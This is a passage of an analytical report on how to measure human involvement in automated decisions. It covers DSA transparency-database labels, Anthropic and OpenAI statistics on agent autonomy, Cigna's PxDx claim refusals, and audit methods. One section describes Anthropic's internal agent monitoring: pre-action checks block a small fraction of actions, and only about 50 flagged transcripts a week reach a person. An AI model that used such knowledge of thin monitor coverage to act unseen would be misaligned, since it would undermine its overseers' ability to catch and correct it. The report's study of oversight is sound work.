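The database also covers only restrictions. If a user reports a post and a moderator leaves it up, the platform files nothing, so the 43% is a share of adverse decisions only. The database has no field for later reversals either, although the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Users had challenged 165 million, according to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek news report on the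 same figures.

Finally, the fields don't distinguish fixed rules from learned models. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* that platforms find terrorist and copyrighted material mostly by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hateful posts may need a combination of software and human review. A hash match and a language model's judgement could both count as fully automated, so the 43% isn't the share of decisions made by AI. A statement of reasons also has no field for identifying the algorithm, unlike the EU's reports on share trades, which give each algorithm its own code.

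### One large filer

The size of the database changes quickly. The European Commission's total for the previous 180 days rose 57% in ten weeks, from 2.42 billion on 24 June 2026 to 3.05 billion on 20 July, 3.65 billion on 17 August and 3.80 billion on 2 September. InfoCom's total for the first half of 2025 is much higher, at more than nine billion. A likely explanation is that a few very large filers changed how much they filed, since platforms probably didn't change their treatment of users' posts that much in so short a time.

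Maynard runs a public dashboard based on the Commission's monthly aggregates. In *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, he reports that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about product listings outside the scope of its service. He warns that nearly any sum across platforms "is really just measuring Google Shopping". His figures may reflect an earlier period, since he puts the total at around two billion statements a month, about three times the recent official rate.

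A filer of this size pulls the pooled share towards its own. In an invented example, a shopping site files 900 statements and marks 40% as fully automated, while a social network files 100 and marks 80%. The pooled share is (360 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 44%. Without the shopping site it would be 80%. If the shopping site files only 300 statements the next year, the pooled share rises to (120 + 80) ÷ 400, or 50%, although neither platform has changed how it decides.

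The same arithmetic applies to the official figure. Let *s* be the largest filer's share of all statements, *a* the proportion of its own statements that it marks as fully automated, and *b* the proportion for all other platforms together. Then

**0.43 = s × a + (1 − s) × b**

Suppose that Google Shopping files 60% of the statements. Given that 43% of all statements are marked as fully automated, the rate for the other 366 platforms would be 92.5% if Google Shopping marks 10% of its own statements that way, and 2.5% if it marks 70%. Once a single platform files more than 57% of the statements, the pooled share of 43% is compatible with any rate from zero to 100% among the others. Analysts can remove this uncertainty by downloading the Commission's daily files for each platform separately.

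### Eight social media platforms

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, made such a comparison for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. They collected all 630.27 million statements that these platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The five platforms below differed greatly in how they marked their decisions:

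| Platform | Statements (millions) | How the platform marked its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 | None fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.3 | About 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 | About 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 | None fully automated |
| X | 0.2 | Nearly all not automated |

The other three, YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn, together filed 54.5 million statements. The pooled share of statements marked as fully automated across all eight platforms would be 24% if these three marked none that way and 33% if they marked all of them. Without TikTok, the range would be zero to 12%, because TikTok accounts for most of the statements marked as fully automated, though it filed just over a quarter of the total.

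Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, from late September 2023 to late January 2024, and found, in sharp contrast, that the platforms enforced the "vast majority" of decisions automatically. This doesn't mean that platforms have since returned to human moderation, because whether most decisions count as automatic depends on how one treats the partially automated ones, and the mix of platforms has also changed. Pinterest now files about two statements per monthly user. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) reported 0.5, but its data covered only the database's first 100 days, so Pinterest's pace has roughly doubled rather than quadrupled.

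Papaevangelou and Votta also found that automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones, so analysts can use speed to check the labels. X fails this check. It marked practically all of its statements as not automated, but also reported acting on the same day that users posted the content. The database stores dates without times, so "the same day" could mean within seconds or after several hours. A moderator could easily deal with one post that quickly, but Trujillo and colleagues consider it implausible that moderators did so for practically all of some 218,000 statements.

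Slow action is weaker evidence that a person was involved. Pinterest's median delay was 372 days, but the delay is measured from when the content was created, not from when someone reported it, so software could have removed a year-old image as soon as it found it. A moderator might also have judged one image, after which software removed every copy. "Partially automated" would then fairly describe the whole process, but most of the individual removals would have had no human input.

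### Checking the database against the platforms' own reports

The DSA also requires platforms to publish regular transparency reports, with totals for their moderation. The Commission introduced standard templates for them in July 2025, which allowed Trujillo and colleagues to compare the two sources by program. They looked at actions that platforms had taken on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions. The counts should match, but for several platforms they were far apart:

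| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Together, these reports contain 163 million more actions than the database. X files statements only about illegal content that someone has reported to it, so the database is missing the 20.9 million actions X took on its own initiative. Even if X's statements were labelled correctly, the automated share of its decisions could not be calculated from them. The counts for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's adverts matched fairly well.

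Trujillo and colleagues then compared the proportion of these actions that involved automation in each source. With so many records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they measured the size of the difference with a statistic called Cohen's h:

**h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two proportions, and the angles are in radians. The result is 0 if the proportions are equal and π (about 3.14) if one is 0% and the other is 100%. The same difference in percentage points gives a larger h near either end of the scale. For example, 50% and 60% give an h of 0.20, while 89% and 99% give 0.48. This suits a comparison of automation rates, because a rise from 89% to 99% cuts the share left to people from 11% to 1%.

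For YouTube's adverts, h was 1.5, about as large as the difference between 50% and 99.9%. YouTube counted almost the same number of these actions in both places, 49.0 million in the database and 48.3 million in its transparency report, so it was apparently describing much the same decisions but classifying them differently. Pinterest and LinkedIn also had very large differences, and like YouTube they reported much more automation in their transparency reports than in the database.

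For this comparison, Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions in the database as automated, because platforms use the labels so differently. That makes the result for Pinterest puzzling, since its report could hardly show a much higher proportion if 99% of its decisions were at least partially automated. The calculation probably also took account of detection, which Pinterest marked as not automated in almost every case.

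The same method showed a small difference for Facebook. Its transparency report describes extensive automated moderation, but Facebook marked no statement as fully automated, so it seems to label as "partially automated" many decisions that the report describes as automatic. According to Trujillo and colleagues, earlier work, including *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), had found the same mismatch at Facebook, Instagram and X.

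The pooled share depends heavily on the choice of label. The table below repeats the earlier calculation for all eight platforms and then moves some decisions into the "fully automated" category. The lowest and highest figures differ because YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn could have marked anywhere from none to all of their statements as fully automated.

| Decisions counted as fully automated | Lowest share | Highest share |
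|---|---|---|
| Those that platforms marked that way | 24% | 33% |
| Also Pinterest's partially automated decisions | 51% | 60% |
| Also every decision by Facebook and Instagram | 89% | 97% |

The last row is an extreme case, since Facebook and Instagram don't claim that software alone made all their decisions. But the second row requires only that Pinterest's database entries are wrong and that its transparency report is right in describing very high levels of solely automated moderation. In that case, correcting Pinterest's label alone would add 27 percentage points.

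### What a declared actor type needs

Unlike the event logs, the database has a compulsory field for automation, a fixed list of values and a public copy of every record. Its labels are still unreliable, partly because each platform decides what they mean. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission to explicitly define solely, partially and non-automated moderation. They rated the quality of X's database entries 1 out of 5 and that of its transparency report 4.67, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the two. Some platforms may also have reasons to prefer one label, but teams that interpret a vague term differently could produce the same contradictions.

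The invented insurer could have the same problem if it had to label its claims with the Commission's three values. Even with every field filled in, it could report a fully automated share of 85% if it marked the examiners' approvals in Group B as partially automated, 98% if it treated them as nominal, or zero if it reasoned that no claim was fully automated because people wrote and supervise all its software.

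A regulator could avoid this by asking platforms for facts instead of labels, such as when a person opened the item, as in the fuller record suggested for Claim 1002. It could then apply one definition of "fully automated" to every platform. Platforms could still enter false facts, but an auditor can check opening times against the platform's access records for a sample of cases. A label like "partially" is harder to test because access records don't show what the platform meant by it.

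## How often is a person involved when AI agents act?

AI developers can check their agents' traces for signs that a person took part, without asking anyone for a label, because the traces pass through their own computers. There are far too many traces for staff to read, so Anthropic and OpenAI use AI models to classify them. In 2026 both companies published figures on how much people are involved when agents act.

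### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Its broadest dataset is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to connect their own software to its model, Claude. Anthropic also studied sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent.

Claude itself classified the API calls. For each one it received the context, including the customer's standing instructions to the agent and the conversation so far. It then judged whether a person was involved, how complex the task was and whether the action could be undone, with the option of answering that it couldn't tell. These were the main results:

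- 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

More calls had a safeguard than involved a person because some safeguards, such as spending limits, restrict an agent without anyone present. "In the loop in some way" is also a looser test than human input, which requires an act that could have changed the outcome.

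The roughly 8,000 irreversible calls, 0.8% of the total, are probably the closest to decisions that bind an organisation. The overall percentages don't show how many of them involved a person. Since 27% of all calls appeared to have no person involved, that group could include all of the irreversible calls or none of them. Some of the actions may also not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

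### Why 73% is an upper bound

Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that when Claude reported no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A trace can contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. The insurer would have the same problem with an agent that reads patients' letters.

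Suppose Claude marks 730 of 1,000 calls as involving a person and 270 as not. If the 270 are all correct but one in ten of the 730 is wrong, people were involved in 657 calls, or 66%. If one in five is wrong, the share is 58%. Because almost all the errors are calls wrongly marked as involving a person, the true share is likely to be below 73%, and an analyst who has measured the error rate can correct for it. A note to the study gives 80% as the upper bound on direct human oversight, but 80% is the share of calls with any safeguard, so 73% is the more relevant limit.

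The 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible to Claude in the trace. If an agent places a proposed refusal in a queue and an examiner later decides the claim in another program, the trace shows no person. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe such later reviews, and counting them could put total human involvement above 73%.

### Why long tasks count for more

Anthropic sampled tool calls rather than tasks, so a task with many calls was more likely to appear in the sample. Suppose agents carry out 100 tasks. Ninety have two calls each, with a person involved in both, and ten have 82 calls each, with nobody involved. People are then involved in 90% of the tasks but only 180 of the 1,000 calls, or 18%.

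An analyst who knew how many calls each task contained could correct for this by giving longer tasks' calls less weight:

**share of tasks = (h₁/m₁ + h₂/m₂ + … + hₖ/mₖ) ÷ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₖ)**

Here *k* is the number of calls in the sample, *mⱼ* is the number of calls in the task that call *j* belongs to, and *hⱼ* is 1 if a person was involved and 0 if not. In the example, the short tasks add 180 × 1/2 = 90 to the denominator and the long ones add 820 × 1/82 = 10. Only the short tasks add to the numerator, so the result is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. Anthropic can't make this correction for its API sample, because it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session.

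### Complexity and experience

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

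The API data don't show how experienced a user is, but the Claude Code data do. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.

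Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, ready to intervene. It therefore advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action. The company sells these agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its data show that counting only approvals would miss some human involvement. The data can't show how closely people watch the roughly 91% of turns that even experienced users don't interrupt.

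Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, offering a choice is at about level 2 or 3 and seeking approval is at level 5. These stops are good evidence of human input where the user's answer could change what the agent did next. A log could capture them by storing the question, the options and the answer as one event.

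### The R&D Automation Index

The February study mostly covers customers' agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers the company's own work. It sets out measurements of how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

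For the first of these, Anthropic created the R&D Automation Index, using a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI had divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and had rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI automates it. Anthropic applied the levels to work its own staff and agents had done, drawing on internal records that included messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The results below are for August 2026 and come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with the shares for AL3 and below worked out from the others:

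| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement to less than collaboration | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can perform large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

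Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, including the 26% that it leads. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

None of these percentages measures the share of decisions made by AI. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt, so they may have made the most important choice before Claude starts. "Supervises" could mean anything from approving a result beforehand to reading about it afterwards, so the 26% could include both work whose outcome a person decided and work that nobody checked in time to change it.

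As with the insurer's claims, the share also depends on how tasks are weighted. A laboratory might have 80 coding tasks of two hours each and 20 planning tasks of 32 hours each. If AI leads 26 of the coding tasks and none of the planning tasks, it leads 26% of all tasks but 6.5% of the hours (52 of 800). Two companies could therefore use the same five levels above zero and still publish figures that can't be compared, because they weighted the work differently.

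### An AI rating AI's work

Anthropic used its own models to rate the records for the index. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The hand checks in the February study showed whether Claude tended to overestimate or underestimate human involvement, but those results don't apply to the index, which involves a different question and different records. A model might overstate an agent's contribution because the agent wrote a long account of its work, or understate it if an engineer reported the agent's result on Slack as her own.

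Measuring a trend also requires a consistent rater. If a newer model rated August's records and was more likely to classify work as "led", the share would rise even if the work stayed the same. A rise from under 1% to 26% seems too large for a change of rater to explain fully, but it could explain part of it. A developer could test this by having one model rate both months' records, and by asking people who don't know the records' dates to rate a sample.

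Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such measures, but the public may find it hard to follow the evaluators' reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

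METR was assessing how much AI speeds up research, which differs from the share of work that AI leads. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks but every experiment still waited for scarce computing power, research might be hardly any faster.

### A billion checks and fifty cases

According to Anthropic's figures, its monitoring system passes little of its agents' activity to people. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and software checked every action before the agent carried it out. Mint reports that the software analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

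A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On those figures, one case reaches a person for every one to two million transcripts.

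The review of these 50 cases came later, so it doesn't count as human input on the original actions. Employees who set the agents to work may still have been involved in the rest, by following what the agents did, approving some steps or stopping them. The billion "decisions" are also much smaller than an insurer's decision on a claim. They appear to be individual actions an agent is about to take, and most of them probably don't bind anyone.

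### OpenAI's count of interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts human involvement by task. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

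The agents therefore completed fewer than half of these tasks without anyone stepping in. The rate for all tasks of that length could be higher or lower, because the figure covers only successes and excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also doesn't distinguish between a task with one brief correction and one where a researcher stepped in twenty times.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents supplied about 76% of the combined working time (3.1 ÷ 4.1). This figure doesn't measure their share of decisions, because one instruction from a researcher can start hours of work by several agents.

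The type of work the agents did is more relevant. OpenAI sorted their output by Epoch AI's six categories, one of which, "Decide", covers choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text and code the agents produced. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Those choices are much closer to the "major corporate decisions" that Kulveit and colleagues want to track. But the volume of output is a poor measure of the agents' influence on such decisions, because a recommendation to cancel a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

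### Calls, tasks and decisions

A tool call is one action by an agent, a task is a piece of work someone gives the agent, and a decision is a choice that binds the organisation. A task such as summarising a medical file may contain hundreds of calls and no decisions. A single call can also carry out many decisions, for example by making a batch of payments.

Suppose the insurer's agents handle 1,000 claims and make ten calls on each. Nine calls look up information and the tenth pays or refuses the claim. An examiner starts every task. She steps in once on 200 claims to correct a misspelled name, and once on another 100 to study the file and decide the outcome.

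| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calls at which the examiner stepped in | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |
| Decisions with human input | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Tasks with at least one intervention | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Tasks that a person started | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |

The insurer could describe any of these as the rate of human involvement. It makes no sense to average Anthropic's 73% of calls with OpenAI's "over half" of successful tasks, or to subtract Anthropic's 26% of R&D work from either, because the figures use different units. They also cover different groups of people and use different tests of involvement, so converting them to one unit wouldn't be enough.

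These figures are also poor estimates for other organisations, because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's API sample. Other fields, such as finance and customer service, each made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic points out that people can test code by running it, which makes it easier to let an agent work alone and catch its mistakes later. An examiner can't test a refusal this way, and checking results in medicine, law or finance may take considerable effort.

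The API sample also covers only agents' actions, whereas an organisation's total includes decisions by staff and fixed rules. If the insurer gave agents 10,000 of its million claims and they settled 27% without human input, that would be 2,700 claims, or 0.27% of the total.

The insurer could still use the method on its own records. It has the agents' traces and the claims database, so it could link each call to a claim and find the call that paid or refused the claim. A model could then judge whether a person had earlier done anything on the claim that could have changed the result. Staff could check a random sample of the model's answers against the complete files. Anthropic could not do this with its customers' data because of its privacy rules.

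## How can one tell whether a recorded human approval was real?

If the examiners' 130,000 approvals in Group B were real, 85% of the invented insurer's claims had no human input; if they were not, 98% had none. A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna depends on the same question, and some of the evidence is public.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Software checks claims against Cigna's list of the diagnoses it accepts for certain tests and treatments, then sends the mismatches to a company doctor, who signs the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors didn't open the patients' files, and one former doctor said that signing 50 refusals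 took ten seconds.

The figures come from internal Cigna documents, including a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each doctor handled. Former doctors confirmed that these cases were refusals. ProPublica doesn't explain how the average of 1.2 seconds was calculated, but the counts allow a separate check. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, or 328 hours at eight hours a day, so the doctor had less than ten seconds per claim even with no other work to do.

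Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives none of its own. It says its doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

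In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Under the definitions used for the invented insurer, software that applies a list of codes is a fixed rule. So even if every signature was nominal, the 300,000 refusals would count as automated decisions but not AI decisions.

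Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd ruled on its motion to dismiss in March 2025. He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits because, Courthouse News reported, the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and violated California's unfair competition law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes the judge's rejection of the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge assumes at that stage that the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding on whether the doctors had only pushed a button.

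Three of the six patients dropped out because a Cigna medical officer said that PxDx had not produced their refusals, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients couldn't tell from outside which process had led to their refusals.

The case is still far from a verdict. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna would respond in January 2027 and the patients would reply in March.

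State laws have since become stricter. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from refusing care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician has to decide, considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers software tools in general, so an insurer can't avoid it by showing that its tool isn't AI. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review.

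### Time spent and files opened

The time between opening a claim and approving it can show that a review was too short, since nobody can read a 40-page file in three seconds. But a long time doesn't show that the examiner read anything, since she may have been on the phone. To set a threshold, the insurer could time a few examiners while they carefully review a sample of each kind of claim, then flag any approval faster than the fastest careful review of that kind.

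This test needs the start and completion times of each task, and many logs record only one of them. *Mining Resource Profiles from Event Logs* (Pika, Leyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for profiling employees that also requires both. With both times, an analyst can also use regression to check whether workload affects how long tasks take. If the insurer's examiners spend four minutes on a claim on quiet days and ten seconds on busy ones, the busy-day approvals deserve a closer look.

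Submitting approvals in batches distorts measurements of review time. Suppose one examiner reads 50 files in 100 minutes and then submits all 50 approvals at once. Another reads nothing and submits 50 approvals after a minute. In both cases the log has 50 approvals with the same timestamp. An analyst who measures the time since the previous approval would find one review that took the whole period and 49 that took no time. Dividing the total time by 50 is fairer, and gives two minutes per file for the first examiner and 1.2 seconds for the second. But an average can hide rushed approvals. An average of 60 seconds over 1,000 approvals could mean a minute for each, or two seconds for 900 of them and nearly ten minutes for the other 100. If the system records when the examiner opened each file, the analyst can measure the reviews separately.

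An unopened file is strong evidence that an approval was nominal when the decision should depend on the file's contents. It is weaker evidence when the examiner could see everything relevant on a summary screen, which is roughly what Cigna claims about its doctors. But a doctor who sees only the codes and the policy can do little more than check that the software matched them correctly, and won't learn if the patient had a good reason for the test that isn't reflected in the codes.

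One of ProPublica's cases shows why this matters and why opening the file isn't enough. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for a man with bone pain, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined the medical record and found the test justified. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so a check based on file access would have counted that review as real.

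### How often reviewers disagree with the software

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that examiners change. Let *e* be the proportion of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the proportion of wrong ones that examiners catch, and *f* the proportion of correct ones that they overturn by mistake. Then

**override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f**

A low rate can mean that the model is good or that the examiners aren't paying attention. In both columns below, examiners override 1.8% of the 130,000 recommendations in Group B, and for simplicity they never overturn a correct one:

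| | Good model, attentive examiners | Poor model, inattentive examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,600 (2%) | 23,400 (18%) |
| Share of those caught | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 2,340 | 2,340 |
| Errors that reach patients | 260 | 21,060 |

The insurer can't tell which column applies without an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since examiners could be overturning correct recommendations.

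Successful appeals can reveal only some of the errors that examiners missed, because few people appeal. ProPublica reported an estimate, from an internal document, that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that Cigna reversed about 80% of the refusals that its customers appealed. But in a later article on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica linked the 80% to prior authorisations, which Cigna decides before treatment, so the figure may not apply to PxDx. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals is weak evidence of how many unappealed refusals were wrong.

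Comparing reviewers' override rates gives some evidence of whether their approvals were real if the insurer assigns claims at random. With ten examiners handling 13,000 claims each and a true override rate of 1.8%, chance alone would keep nearly all of their rates between about 1.5% and 2.1%. If one examiner never overrides the model and another does so 5% of the time, they are treating similar claims differently. The first may be signing everything, or the second may be too ready to disagree. If all ten have the same rate, they may all be careful or all be inattentive. If the insurer gives the difficult claims to its most experienced examiners, the rates should differ anyway.

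An update to the model allows another comparison, even using last year's log. Suppose the old version recommended refusing 20% of claims for scans and the new one recommends refusing 30%, although the claims haven't changed. If the examiners' refusals also rise from 20% to 30%, the model is probably determining the extra refusals. Careful examiners might have found the new version persuasive, but they would have to agree with it on nearly every claim where the two versions differ.

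### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure whether examiners catch errors is to add known errors to their caseload. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and records whether the screener spots them. The insurer could reverse the model's recommendation on a small random sample of claims where the right outcome is clear, and count how often the examiner objects. It would have to hold back those outcomes until a second person had corrected them, or patients would be wrongly refused.

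*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) used the same design to study reliance on AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

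Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who were trained in using AI. Each worked on six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, so the training evidently didn't fully protect them from being misled.

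Both experiments are small, and the participants weren't responsible for real patients. They also show that reviewers can examine a case and still miss an error. The radiologists had to look at each image and choose a rating, so their decisions had human input in the sense used here, but wrong suggestions still swayed many of them. Planted errors therefore measure how well reviewers can correct the software, and an examiner who fails that test may still have read the file properly.

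The insurer could separate the two by comparing routine reviews with careful ones. Suppose examiners who are given ample time and told to check everything catch 80 of 100 planted errors, while examiners in their normal routine catch 24. If each claim gets either a careful review or none, then about 24 ÷ 80, or 30%, of routine approvals are real. In Group B, that would make 39,000 approvals real and 91,000 nominal. The earlier ranges would then narrow to single estimates of 94% for the share without human input and 14% for the AI share.

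If the errors that the insurer plants are more obvious than the model's real mistakes, the test will overstate how well examiners correct the model. Examiners who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual, which makes the estimate less representative of their usual work. The insurer can't plant errors in last year's claims, so it would have to assume that the examiners worked the same way then.

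### Asking people to explain what they approved

Another approach is to question the person who gave the approval. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for AI companies, where staff approve large amounts of AI-written code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the staff responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff would explain the design, the main choices and the results without help from AI. The auditors would look for evidence that the staff understood the work when they approved it, and had not just studied it for the audit. They would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until its staff had filled the gaps in their understanding.

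Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on code review in 2,135 public software projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, both in early 2024 and in the most recent quarters. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes as in early 2024. On changes with detectable AI use, the comment rate was 36% of the early-2024 level. Approval counts would have barely changed, even though reviewers may have paid half as much attention to each line. The evidence is only suggestive, since programmers also submitted much more code and longer changes may need fewer comments per line.

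If auditors pick work at random and a proportion *p* of it would fail, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, while 90 are needed at a rate of 5%. Samples this small can show that a problem exists but can't estimate its size precisely.

The insurer could adapt the idea by picking some of the previous day's refusals and asking the examiner which fact and which policy clause justified each one, and what evidence would have changed her mind. An examiner who never opened the file would struggle to answer. But someone who handles 100 claims a day may forget one by the next morning, so the auditor should let her see the file again and allow for poor memory. The original proposal lets a team pass if at least one member understands each important aspect, but for a single claim,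 the person who signed has to understand it. Nobody has yet piloted the audits at a leading AI company, so we don't know how reliably auditors would agree on a grade.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

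### What the log never recorded

All these tests start from an approval in the log. Sometimes a machine or a person influences the decision without leaving any event.

An examiner working on a Group C claim might paste the medical notes into a chatbot, ask whether the policy covers the treatment, and copy the answer into her refusal. The log would show the file open for twelve minutes and a detailed explanation, so the decision would pass the tests of time and file access. If a chatbot in effect settled 2,000 of the 20,000 claims in Group C, the AI share by count would rise only from 5% to 5.2%, but the share by value would rise from 1.5% to 6%, because these claims average $15,000.

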